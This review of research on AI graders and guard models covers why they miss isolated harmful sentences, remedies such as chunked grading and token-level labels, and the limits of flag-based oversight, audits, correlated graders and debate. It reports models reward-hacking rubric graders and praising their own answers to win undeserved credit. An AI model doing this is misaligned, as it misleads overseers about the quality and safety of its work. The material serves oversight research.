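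Models that reach the correct verdict seem to give the right reason less often when flaws are harder to confirm. They gave the right reason for 94 percent of correct verdicts on hardware designs and, averaged over the eleven models, about 79 percent of those on mathematical proofs. In the earlier study of incomplete medical answers, graders named the same core omission as the clinician in 25 percent of cases. These studies used different models and different rules for a match, so the three figures are only roughly comparable.

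Running code does not settle every dispute, because a program can pass the available tests and fail on another input. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges on coding tasks ran only the test cases that the debating models had supplied in 35 to 70 percent of the false positives, depending on the models involved.

Some harms can also be checked fairly objectively. For example, published guidance can confirm that the double-dose instruction is wrong. But no program or reference page can confirm that a sentence is too dismissive for someone in distress, or that a true description of a weapon is too detailed. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* recognizes three kinds of criticism, none of which covers a true but harmful sentence: that an answer is incorrect, that a question is badly posed, or that an answer is too obscure to check.

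McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that it had found one serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference arises because the first test counted only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers to accept problems that weren't real, and the experiment had no independent test to rule this out.

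Planting flaws avoids part of this problem, and McAleese and colleagues chose the method partly because they hoped to extend it to open-ended tasks with no objective test. But a critique model learns most about the kinds of flaws that people plant. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among its planted bugs. Planted bugs were also easier to find. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's twelve models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Training a model to find harms would need planted examples of dismissive replies, missing warnings and dangerous but true statements, as well as wrong doses.

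Outside code and mathematics, the main problem is sometimes that models don't object to flaws. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations, some of which rested on a flawed premise. In 400 matched pairs, the models flagged 49 percent of the flawed requests and 0.55 percent of the sound ones. When they noticed a flaw, they usually located it well enough. These models were responding to users rather than grading answers, so they might have objected more often if asked directly for criticism.

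*DistressBench* (2026) found a related problem in replies to people in crisis. It took criteria that a model's reply had failed and showed the model one reply that met the criterion and one that did not. The models lost 85 percent of their missing credit on criteria that they could apply correctly when told about them, even though they did not prefer the reply that met them. Only 4 percent involved criteria they couldn't apply. The 85 percent is an upper bound, partly because the models tended to prefer longer replies. A critique model with the same weakness might recognize a missing warning when a rubric mentions it but never point out the omission on its own.

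A critique model can raise many objections and still miss the most important one. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, where objections can seldom be checked by running a program. At all three conferences it covered, one AI reviewer found more of the minor flaws than human reviewers did, but fewer of the critical ones. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) has people rate a critique's correctness separately from its strength. If a critique of the warfarin answer made ten accurate complaints about wording but missed the double dose, it would score well for correctness and poorly for strength.

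## Trials of ways to grade at the level of the sentence

Researchers have tried to help graders find harmful sentences by giving them less text at a time, changing what they attend to, training them on finer labels, and splitting the grading question into parts. Most of these methods help a grader notice a harmful sentence, but they do little when the grader notices the sentence and still judges it harmless.

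### Checking a text in chunks

Chen, Wu and Hu, who hid harmful passages in Wikipedia text, also tested two remedies that need no new training. The first cuts a text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each, and flags the whole text if the model flags any chunk. A 100-word harmful passage makes up 0.3 percent of a 32,768-word text, but 39 percent of a 256-word chunk that contains all of it.

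The best chunk size varied with the length of the text, so they used one part of the data to choose a size for each guard model and text length, then tested those choices on the rest. They left a text whole where splitting didn't help, and they never overturned an "unsafe" verdict on the full text. The table gives average scores over five test sets: the Wikipedia texts, two sets of AI answers lengthened with filler, and two collections of long attacks on chatbots. The scores are F1 for the first three sets and recall for the two attack collections, which include no harmless texts.

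| Guard model | Unaided | With chunks | With sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.2 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 82.3 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 63.4 | 86.1 | 69.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 55.9 | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| NemotronGuard V3 (8B) | 42.7 | 82.7 | 69.5 |
| NemotronGuard V2 (8B) | 39.1 | 79.0 | 67.1 |
| Average | 61.8 | 83.6 | 74.3 |

Grading in chunks raised the average score by about 22 points, and all six models then scored between 79 and 89. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard already scored in that range, so they gained almost nothing. XGuard's gain came mostly from one set of attacks, in which a long series of harmful example conversations had made 88 percent of its outputs unusable. On the other four sets it gained 6 points on average.

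Chunking seems to raise a guard model's performance on long texts to the level it reaches on short ones, but no higher. With 256-word chunks, the average scores for the longest Wikipedia texts imply a recall of about 85 percent. But the models also flagged 45 percent of harmless texts at that length, compared with 14 percent at 256 words, so they must have flagged some harmful texts only because of the filler. If errors on the filler are independent of errors on the hidden passage, the models flagged the passage itself about 77 percent of the time, close to their recall of 79 percent on 256-word texts. Chunking would not help a guard model that misses the double dose in the ten-sentence warfarin answer, because the answer already fits in one chunk.

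More chunks also mean more chances for a false alarm. With 64-word chunks, the models wrongly flagged 22 percent of harmless texts that had 4 chunks, 31 percent of those with 16, and 75 percent of those with 512. If errors had been independent and had continued at the rate implied by the first two figures, the models would have flagged nearly every text with 512 chunks. Clustered errors and differences between the six models probably explain why they didn't flag a quarter of them.

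With the chosen chunk sizes, recall on the Wikipedia texts rose from roughly 55 to 85 percent, but false alarms also rose, from 17 to 29 percent. F1 understates the effect of these false alarms because 58 percent of the texts in that test were harmful. If only 50 of 1,000 texts were harmful, chunking would catch about 15 more harmful texts and wrongly flag about 119 more harmless ones, or about eight extra false alarms for each extra harmful text caught. A developer who sends flagged texts to a second reviewer might accept that, but one who blocks them automatically probably would not. Chunking also required the models to process 1.4 to 2.9 times as much text.

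### Sentences that are harmful only together

Suppose a bathroom cleaning guide contains this instruction near the beginning: "Pour a cup of bleach into the toilet and leave it to stand." A page later is this one: "To remove limescale, pour in white vinegar and leave it overnight." Each is ordinary advice, but bleach and vinegar together release toxic chlorine gas. If the two sentences fall into different chunks, a guard model can judge both chunks correctly and still pass a dangerous guide. Overlapping chunks would help only if the sentences were close together.

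Grading an answer in chunks can also cause a grader to flag harmless text. An answer might say, "Some websites tell people to take two tablets the next day. This is dangerous." If a chunk ends after the first sentence, it contains the bad advice without the warning.

In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) score each segment of a text with an existing guard model, then combine the scores in stages with a probabilistic calculation that uses the relations between segments. A parser identifies these relations based on rhetorical structure theory (RST), which describes how one part of a text explains, contrasts with or sets a condition for another. Zhang and Wan found that this improved detection in long texts for a range of guard models and significantly reduced false alarms.

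The method seems well suited to the quoted bad advice, because the second sentence changes the meaning of the first. It may help less with the bleach and vinegar example. If the guard model scores both sentences as safe, the calculation has no high score to use, and linking the sentences as parts of the same instructions does not add the missing fact that mixing bleach and vinegar releases toxic gas.

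### Sharpening attention

The second remedy that Chen, Wu and Hu tested leaves the text whole and changes selected attention heads. To counter the spread of attention in long texts, it divides each selected head's scores by a temperature τ between 0 and 1. This widens the gaps between the scores before the softmax turns them into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ))

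In the earlier example, 30 harmful tokens each scored 3 higher than 30,000 others and together held about 2 percent of the attention. Halving the temperature doubles the gap to 6. Each harmful token then counts as much as about 403 others, so their share of the attention rises to 12,103 / (12,103 + 30,000), or about 29 percent.

This method doesn't require anyone to know where the harmful passage is, unlike the earlier experiment that multiplied the attention on that passage. But it magnifies every gap in the scores, including gaps that favor harmless text. Suppose 30 of the harmless tokens describe a battle and score 4 instead of 0. Halving the temperature then gives those tokens 68 percent of the attention and the harmful ones only 9 percent. Chen, Wu and Hu tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.5 gave the highest average F1 at every length. The magnified gaps may be why the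 lowest temperature did not work best.

Sharpening raised the six-model average by about 13 points. On the longest Wikipedia texts, it raised F1 from 40 to 56, while splitting the texts into 256-word chunks raised F1 to 78. False alarms on the Wikipedia texts increased from 17 to 22 percent, though they fell on both sets of lengthened answers. Sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as much text as a single check, and only developers who can change the model's internal calculations can use it.

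Sharpening also can't help a grader that gives the double-dose instruction the same attention score as the other nine sentences, because dividing equal scores leaves them equal.

### Training on word and token labels

Labels on sentences, words or tokens can show a grader directly where the harm is. Several developers have used them to build monitors that check an answer while a chatbot is still writing it.

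Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each token as it appears and stops the answer after a set number of harmful ones. For the training data, a language model labeled each sentence in about 29,000 answers, and a rule then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. In the double-dose instruction, this rule would mark "forgot" and "tablet" but might skip "two" because it is a number.

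Training also pushed the monitor to make its overall verdict consistent with its token scores. If v is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and m is the highest score of any token, training favored high values of

1 − v + v × m

When v is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the value is only 0.19, because the monitor has classified the answer as harmful without finding a harmful token. Raising m to 0.9 increases the value to 0.91. The rule requires a harmful answer to have at least one high-scoring token, but that token can be in the wrong place.

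The monitor scored a macro-F1 above 0.95 after reading an average of 18 percent of each answer. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 0.97. A grader of the same size trained on complete answers scored 0.79 on unfinished ones and wrongly stopped 37 percent of the harmless answers. Developers can choose how many harmful tokens the monitor waits for before stopping an answer. As Li and colleagues raised this number from 1 to 10, precision rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from 0.99 to 0.91.

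All these scores measure whether the verdict on each answer was correct, not whether the right words were marked. The test also provides little evidence about how well monitors catch isolated harms. In the harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46 percent of sentences were labeled harmful, or about ten per answer, so a monitor could miss nine of them and still stop the answer.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a way to turn a whole-response label into token labels. Several language models continue an unsafe answer from each point in it, and the team's own whole-response guard model grades the results. A point qualifies if the guard model flags at least 85 percent of the continuations and a second model classifies the text so far as unsafe. Every token from the first qualifying point to the end is labeled unsafe.

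In the warfarin answer, a correct boundary would fall in sentence 7, but the method would also label sentences 8 to 10 "unsafe". It therefore teaches a model where harm begins, but not where it ends or whether a second harm follows.

The team tested the resulting streaming model on 813 answers in which human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. The model's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86 percent of them. This is some of the best evidence that finer labels improve localization, although the team had removed answers the annotators disagreed on. On ordinary verdicts, the streaming model scored about two points lower than the whole-response version, which can use the full answer as context.

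Training on token labels did not protect the streaming model from dilution. In the Wikipedia test, its strict version's recall fell from 85 percent at 256 words to 18 percent at 32,768 words. The strict whole-response version's recall fell less. The two models differ in design as well as in training labels, so the labels may not be the reason for the larger drop.

### Training on unfinished answers

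In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model on complete answers and on answers cut off partway. They cut a harmful answer off just before its first harmful sentence and labeled that version safe, then added the next piece and labeled the longer version unsafe. As in the paired tests with one planted error, the two versions share a question, topic and opening.

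On average across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within the first two "sentences" and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of safe answers at some point. Its splitter also cuts at commas, producing pieces that average about ten tokens, so two of them are often shorter than one ordinary sentence.

The count also starts at the beginning of the answer rather than at the harmful passage. If SentGuard flagged the warfarin answer after its first sentence, which only explains what the drug does, the test would record a very early success, even though the double dose comes six sentences later. Many harmful answers are probably harmful from the start, but the measure can't distinguish quick detection of harm from a good guess based on the opening.

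Comparing the model with and without the unfinished answers gives clearer evidence that they changed its behavior. On one test set, they raised the share of unsafe answers flagged within two pieces from 61 to 89 percent. Yu and colleagues argue that a lower threshold for flagging doesn't fully explain the gain, because the advantage persisted later in the answers. The comparison omits the two versions' false-alarm rates, which would have settled the question. On complete answers, SentGuard's average F1 was 88.7, almost the same as Qwen3Guard's 88.5.

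SentGuard checks each piece of an answer while the chatbot writes the next, and the user sees a piece only after it has passed. Each check takes about 36 milliseconds, which is also the total delay at ordinary speeds. Waiting for a check after every piece would add 576 milliseconds to an average answer of 16 pieces.

### Small trained models and large prompted ones

The streaming studies mainly reward early verdicts, but *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) measures whether detectors mark the right words. Its dataset covers answers that a chatbot writes after using a tool, such as a currency converter or a database. The errors include values that contradict the tool's output, claims the output doesn't support, and offers to do things that no available tool can do.

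| Detector | Training data | Response-level F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 95.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | ToolHACE | 93.4 | 76.1 |
| ModernBERT-base | ToolHACE | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-UHead | ToolHACE | 91.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 72.0 | 44.3 |
| Kimi 2.6 | None (prompted) | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | None (prompted) | 65.0 | 65.8 |

The two small Qwen models marked spans better than the much larger prompted ones. Adding examples to the prompts changed the large models' span scores by at most two points. The prompted models may be further behind than the table shows, because the span score covers only faulty answers in which the detector identified the right type of error.

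Training on the right data did not guarantee good span scores. The first four detectors all scored above 91 on whole responses, but their span scores ranged from 31 to 79. A developer who compared only the response-level scores would have seen little reason to prefer Qwen3.5-2B to ModernBERT, and might have chosen a detector that usually marks the wrong words. The version of Qwen3.5-2B trained on RAGTruth, a dataset of errors in answers based on retrieved documents, also beat GPT-4o on whole responses but did much worse on spans.

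Most of the errors come from deliberate edits, which left cues unrelated to the errors themselves. In an early version of the dataset, 99 percent of the answers that offered an impossible action ended with a phrase beginning "Would you like". Ivanov and colleagues replaced the phrase and put similar endings into correct answers. They also found that two other types of error could be identified from the length of the answer alone, so they added correct answers of matching length. The trained models may still benefit from unnoticed cues that the prompted models had no chance to learn.

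### Where the fine labels come from

Marking spans by hand is slow, so all four projects relied heavily on models to make or check their labels. This can hide the misses that finer-grained training is supposed to fix. Suppose a labeling model marks only 60 of 100 harmful sentences. A grader that copies it perfectly will miss the other 40. If the test labels come from the same model, the grader's measured recall will be 100 percent, although its true recall is 60 percent.

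To build the dataset for the Streaming Content Monitor, Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if the labeling model found at least one harmful sentence in it, and a harmless answer only if it found none. The final dataset has 12,837 of the original 14,064 harmful answers and 16,245 of the 29,564 harmless ones. Removing contradictory labels makes training cleaner, but it also removes the answers that a test of localization most needs, the harmful ones in which the labeling model could not find the harm.

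Qwen3Guard's token labels depend on the team's own whole-response guard model. That model's categories don't mention medical advice, so it might not flag the double dose in any continuation, and the streaming model would have no boundary to learn from. The human-marked sentences are therefore a more informative test than agreement with the automatic labels. For SentGuard, Yu and colleagues recruited no outside annotators and checked only some of the labels by hand.

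ToolHACE is less exposed to this problem because most of its errors come from deliberate edits, whose locations are known. Models labeled the errors that arose naturally, and three models also checked the test set. Ten people then reviewed 500 examples and agreed with 90 to 97 percent of the labels, depending on the type of error. However, deliberate edits give reliable locations only for the kinds of error that someone thought to insert.

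### Splitting the question instead of the text

A developer can also split the rubric into parts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, compared this with grading from a single rubric. One test used 596 AI responses from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Three people had judged whether each response carried out the request, which gave it a score from 0 to 3.

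A model split the rubric into three criteria with three parts each, and a program used artificial examples to choose each part's weight. All five graders did worse with the split rubric. GPT-4.1's average error rose from 0.098 to 0.235 of the scale, or from about 0.3 to 0.7 points out of 3. On student essays, the other four graders again did worse with the split rubric, while GPT-4.1's error was nearly the same with either method.

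Dev and colleagues think the weights fitted the artificial examples too closely. Adding up the parts may also have made the harm count too little in the score. If nine parts have equal weight and only one covers dangerous instructions, a response that fails that part loses only a ninth of the marks, however dangerous it is.

A related method gave mixed results. For each of 48 biology questions, experts listed 1 to 22 specific items that an answer should contain, and the grader checked the items one by one. This reduced the error of the three smaller models (Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 0.263 to 0.155) but slightly increased that of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On a set of tasks in which AI agents tried to order DNA sequences, checking items separately increased the error of all five models. The graders were all older models that do not reason at length before answering, so newer graders could behave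 differently. The study compared only the graders' scores, so the effect on localization is unknown.

Splitting the text and splitting the rubric change different things, so these results are not evidence against splitting the text. Splitting the text increases the harmful share of what the grader reads without changing the question, but it can separate a sentence from its context. Splitting the rubric narrows the question, and the harmful share stays the same because the grader still reads the whole text. This helps most when a criterion names the harm. For example, a grader asked "Does the answer recommend a double dose?" can go straight to sentence 7, but if asked "Is the answer medically sound?" it has to search all ten sentences.

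The methods also combine their results differently. One flagged chunk is enough to flag a whole text, but under a weighted rubric, good marks on some criteria can offset a failure on another. A developer could prevent this by automatically failing any text that contains a dangerous instruction.

A grader can also keep the whole text in view and judge one sentence at a time, as in Domhan and Zhu's translation study and the sentence test in *JuICE*. This helps the grader notice a harm, but it still has to judge the sentence. Numbering the sentences is often enough for reporting. The table shows which of the three stages each remedy mainly helps.

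| Remedy | Stage it mainly helps | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking chunks separately | Noticing; also narrows the location to a chunk | More false alarms; 1.4 to 2.9 times as much text; lost context between chunks |
| Combining chunk scores with RST-Guarder | Noticing, and judging where nearby text changes the meaning | Parsing every text and scoring each segment |
| Sharpening attention | Noticing | Access to the model's internals; 1.5 to 1.8 times as much text; some extra false alarms |
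| Streaming Content Monitor | Noticing early | Word labels; a choice between missed harms and false stops |
| Qwen3Guard's token labels | Noticing, and reporting where harm begins | Many model runs to make the labels; about two points of F1 |
| SentGuard's training on unfinished answers | Noticing early | Labels for partial answers; a check on every piece; a short delay |
| Training on ToolHACE | All three, for errors that the tool's output can reveal | New labeled data for other kinds of error |
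| Splitting the rubric | Noticing, if a criterion names the harm | Less accurate scores in most of RAND's tests; more model runs |

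## What the misses mean for oversight that relies on models to flag problems

None of these remedies finds every harmful sentence, so developers who use graders must decide what people should still read. One option is flag-based review, in which a grader reads every response and people read only the ones it flags. This is a simple form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) frames the underlying question as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

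### The argument for flag-based review

The case for flag-based review rests on four premises:

1. People cannot read everything.
2. The grader flags most of the responses that contain a serious harm.
3. People who check a flag can tell whether it is correct.
4. The flagged responses show people how well the grader is working.

People can't read every answer. When CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of long answers, each pair took an average of 419 seconds, or about three and a half minutes per answer. At that speed, reading 100,000 answers a day would take more than 700 people working full time.

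Whether graders flag most serious problems depends on the model and the problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses, one with misbehavior and one without. The models missed from under 10 percent to about 70 percent of the misbehavior, and those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The benchmark does not check whether a model located the problem, so a correct verdict gets full credit even if the model objected to a harmless passage.

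When the prompt told the models to quote evidence for each flag, they missed fewer open safety violations, such as compliance with a harmful request, but raised many more false alarms. Quoting helped little with sycophancy, where a response shifts toward a cue in the user's message. Yang and colleagues suggest that this kind of problem often spreads through a response and leaves no single passage to quote. Training on known problems didn't reliably help the models catch others. After training on examples of insecure code, a small model caught every case of that problem but missed 86 percent of the cases in which code exploited a loophole in the task.

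Graders also tend to miss flaws in work that is too hard for them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), models checked whether solutions to difficult science problems had avoided the reasoning the problem was meant to test. In most of their remaining errors, they missed shortcuts in problems they could not have solved themselves. This is a serious weakness for scalable oversight, which people need most for work this difficult.

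The premise that people can check a flag depends on where the flag points. If a grader flags the warfarin answer but quotes the sound advice about blood tests, a pharmacist may dismiss the flag, and the double dose still reaches the patient. If reviewers read only the quoted passage, the share of harmful responses that they can stop is at most

share of harmful responses flagged × share of those flags that quote a harmful passage

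A grader that flags 90 percent of harmful responses and quotes a harmful passage in 60 percent of those would let reviewers stop 54 percent of harmful responses. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged nearly all failed computer-use runs but identified the exact step of the first mistake in only about a third, so reviewers would often have had to read beyond the step it named.

People may also trust a flag too much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges listened to one AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which lowered their accuracy.

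### What reviewers cannot learn from flags

The last premise is false. People who see only flagged responses learn about the grader's false alarms but not about its misses. Suppose two graders each read 10,000 responses, 100 of which are harmful:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on harmful responses | 80 | 20 |
| Flags on sound responses | 80 | 20 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Misses | 20 | 80 |
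| Recall | 80% | 20% |

Reviewers confirm half of the flags from each grader. Grader B raises fewer flags, but a good grader would also raise fewer if the responses had become safer.

The blind spot can also lead developers to make a grader worse. Suppose the developer of grader A raises its threshold, and it now flags 50 harmful responses and 10 sound ones. Precision rises from 50 to 83 percent, and reviewers have 60 responses to read instead of 160. Misses also rise, from 20 to 50, but the reviewers can measure only the improvements. If the developer then retrains the grader on the reviewers' decisions, it will learn to avoid its false alarms but get no examples of the harms it missed.

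User complaints reveal some misses, but a person who takes a double dose of warfarin and bleeds a few days later may not connect the bleeding to the dose.

### How many unflagged responses to audit

The direct way to learn about misses is to have people read a random sample of the responses that the grader passed. If a share p of unflagged responses contain a harm, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is

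1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1 percent, this reaches 95 percent at n = 299. The required sample is roughly 3 divided by p:

| Unflagged responses that contain a harm | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At three and a half minutes each, 299 responses take about 17 hours to read, which is feasible for most developers. But even if none of them is harmful, the grader could be missing most harmful responses. Suppose a grader checks 100,000 responses and flags 500, and reviewers confirm 400 of the flags. If an audit of 299 unflagged responses finds no harmful ones, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of the 99,500 unflagged responses are harmful. That allows for up to 995 misses, which would put the grader's recall at only 29 percent. If an audit of 2,995 found no harmful responses,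 the limit at the same confidence level would be about 100 misses, which would put recall at 80 percent or more.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every harm they read. In the test by Saunders and colleagues, people working alone found only 27 percent of the flaws hidden in summaries. Auditors with that success rate would need to read 1,109 responses instead of 299 to have a 95 percent chance of catching a harm that appears in 1 percent of responses.

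Misses on one topic can escape a general audit. If one response in 1,000 concerns warfarin, a random sample of 299 has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one. A developer who worries about drug advice should therefore draw a separate sample of unflagged answers about drugs.

### Why a second grader may not help

Adding a second grader seems like a cheaper way to catch misses. If each grader misses half of the harms and their errors are independent, both miss only a quarter. If their errors are identical, they still miss half, and the second grader adds nothing. For two graders that each miss a share m, with a correlation of ρ between their misses,

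share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Each grader misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.56 | Both miss, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 39% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 6% | 10% |

The middle value comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had graders choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

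Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent graders:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three leading models count as 1.4 independent graders. Ten graders built from five smaller models, with two prompts each, have a correlation of 0.21 and count as 3.5 independent graders. On a safety dataset, the three leading models had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average model alone, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

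Wrong labels may explain part of the correlation among accurate graders. If 4 percent of the labels were wrong and all three models chose correctly on those pairs, about half of each model's apparent errors would be correct choices that the other two also made. Adjusting for how hard each pair was for the smaller models barely changed the correlation on the general dataset, but the adjustment would not remove the effect of wrong labels.

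Choosing models from different companies did not help in this study, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Combining strong and weak models helped more, since their errors had a correlation of only 0.07, but weak graders make more mistakes. On the general dataset, a mixed group of eleven graders was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. Its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the three leading models.

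A developer might instead run a cheap grader on everything and send only its uncertain verdicts to a better one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two fast classifiers that give a probability for each permitted answer. General-purpose models repeated 96 percent of one classifier's most confident errors and 86.5 percent of the other's. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half. More expensive models repeated them too. Sending uncertain cases to a second grader improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. On some of these tasks, the models may have disagreed with the human raters because the raters followed unwritten conventions.

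Graders can disagree without catching different harms. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models judged the safety of chatbot answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.60 for English answers about violence and similar topics, but −0.04 for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Much of the disagreement on these latter answers was about what "safe" means, since Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of them unsafe on the ground that an AI should not give such advice at all. Adding it as another grader would therefore flag most answers of this kind. The researchers also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often overlooked missing warnings, although it was prompted to check for them.

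### Training a model against a grader that misses harms

A grader's misses can do more damage when its scores train another model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A common method called GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

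Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about the missed warfarin tablet. Two recommend a double dose and score 0.8 because the grader rewards their clear instructions. Two only refer the person to the clinic and score 0.6. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the dangerous answers have an advantage of +1 and the safe ones −1. Deducting 0.4 for the double dose would reverse these advantages. If the grader misses a harm, the model receives no penalty for it, and training will encourage the harm if it helps the answer score well in some other way.

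*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls. Random noise tends to cancel out over many updates, but a consistent failure to penalize one kind of harm does not.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often models earned undeserved credit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three stronger models regraded the answers at regular intervals. The table shows the share of the model's newly earned credit that was for criteria all three panel models marked as unmet.

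| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas it kept improving with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader.

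Even the better grader could not penalize problems that the rubrics didn't cover. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9 percent concerned whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 86 percent of prompts when judging with the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.1 points and factual correctness had fallen by 0.85. These comparisons rely on models rather than clinicians, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, but the result makes sense because a rubric that lists only things to mention doesn't penalize an answer for including a dangerous sentence.

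Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reported a similar split in *Rubric Dropout*. As they trained a model on medical questions, the training grader's score climbed to 72 percent, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31 percent and then declined. Ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step made the rubric harder to exploit but did not stop the decline. On science questions, ignoring about half of the criteria reduced the decline after the peak from 21.5 to 16.4 points.

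Some models learn to raise their scores by praising their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) searched for answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, then had a model regrade them. The model was told to quote supporting text and not to reward such claims alone. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Requiring a quotation can therefore expose missing content, but it would not by itself reveal a harmful sentence that no criterion mentions.

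A grader's mistakes seem to affect answers to new questions mainly when they follow a pattern. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a grader rewarded isolated wrong answers, the trained model memorized them, but only about 9 percent of the effect carried over to new questions. But one strict grader rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On questions that weren't in the training data, the trained model then refused to name 98 percent of those capitals that it had known before. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five graders didn't prevent it, because the graders made the same mistake.

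These graders rejected good answers, whereas a grader that misses harms accepts bad ones. The study did not test whether tolerance for a type of harm spreads in the same way, but its results still give auditors a reason to look for patterns in a grader's misses as well as count them.

### Debate and the problem of finding the flaw

Debate is more promising. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. One correctly identified flaw can decide the debate. If one model defends the warfarin answer and the other quotes sentence 7, the judge can look up the guidance on missed doses without studying the other nine sentences. Training also rewards the second model for finding the most damaging flaw, because that helps it win.

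Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is often easier than finding it. Mittal and Arike's graders, for example, caught far more faulty math steps when told which step to judge than when they had to search for the error themselves.

But a debater still has to find the flaw, and if both debaters miss the same errors as the judge, neither will mention the double dose. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a harder version of this problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A long argument can be wrong even though neither debater can feasibly work out which step fails. The honest debater then has no specific flaw to show the judge.

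Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give a theoretical reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designing debates in which an honest debater can always succeed with manageable computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. They prove that a winning honest strategy exists in those debates, but a real model might still lack the medical knowledge to object to sentence 7.

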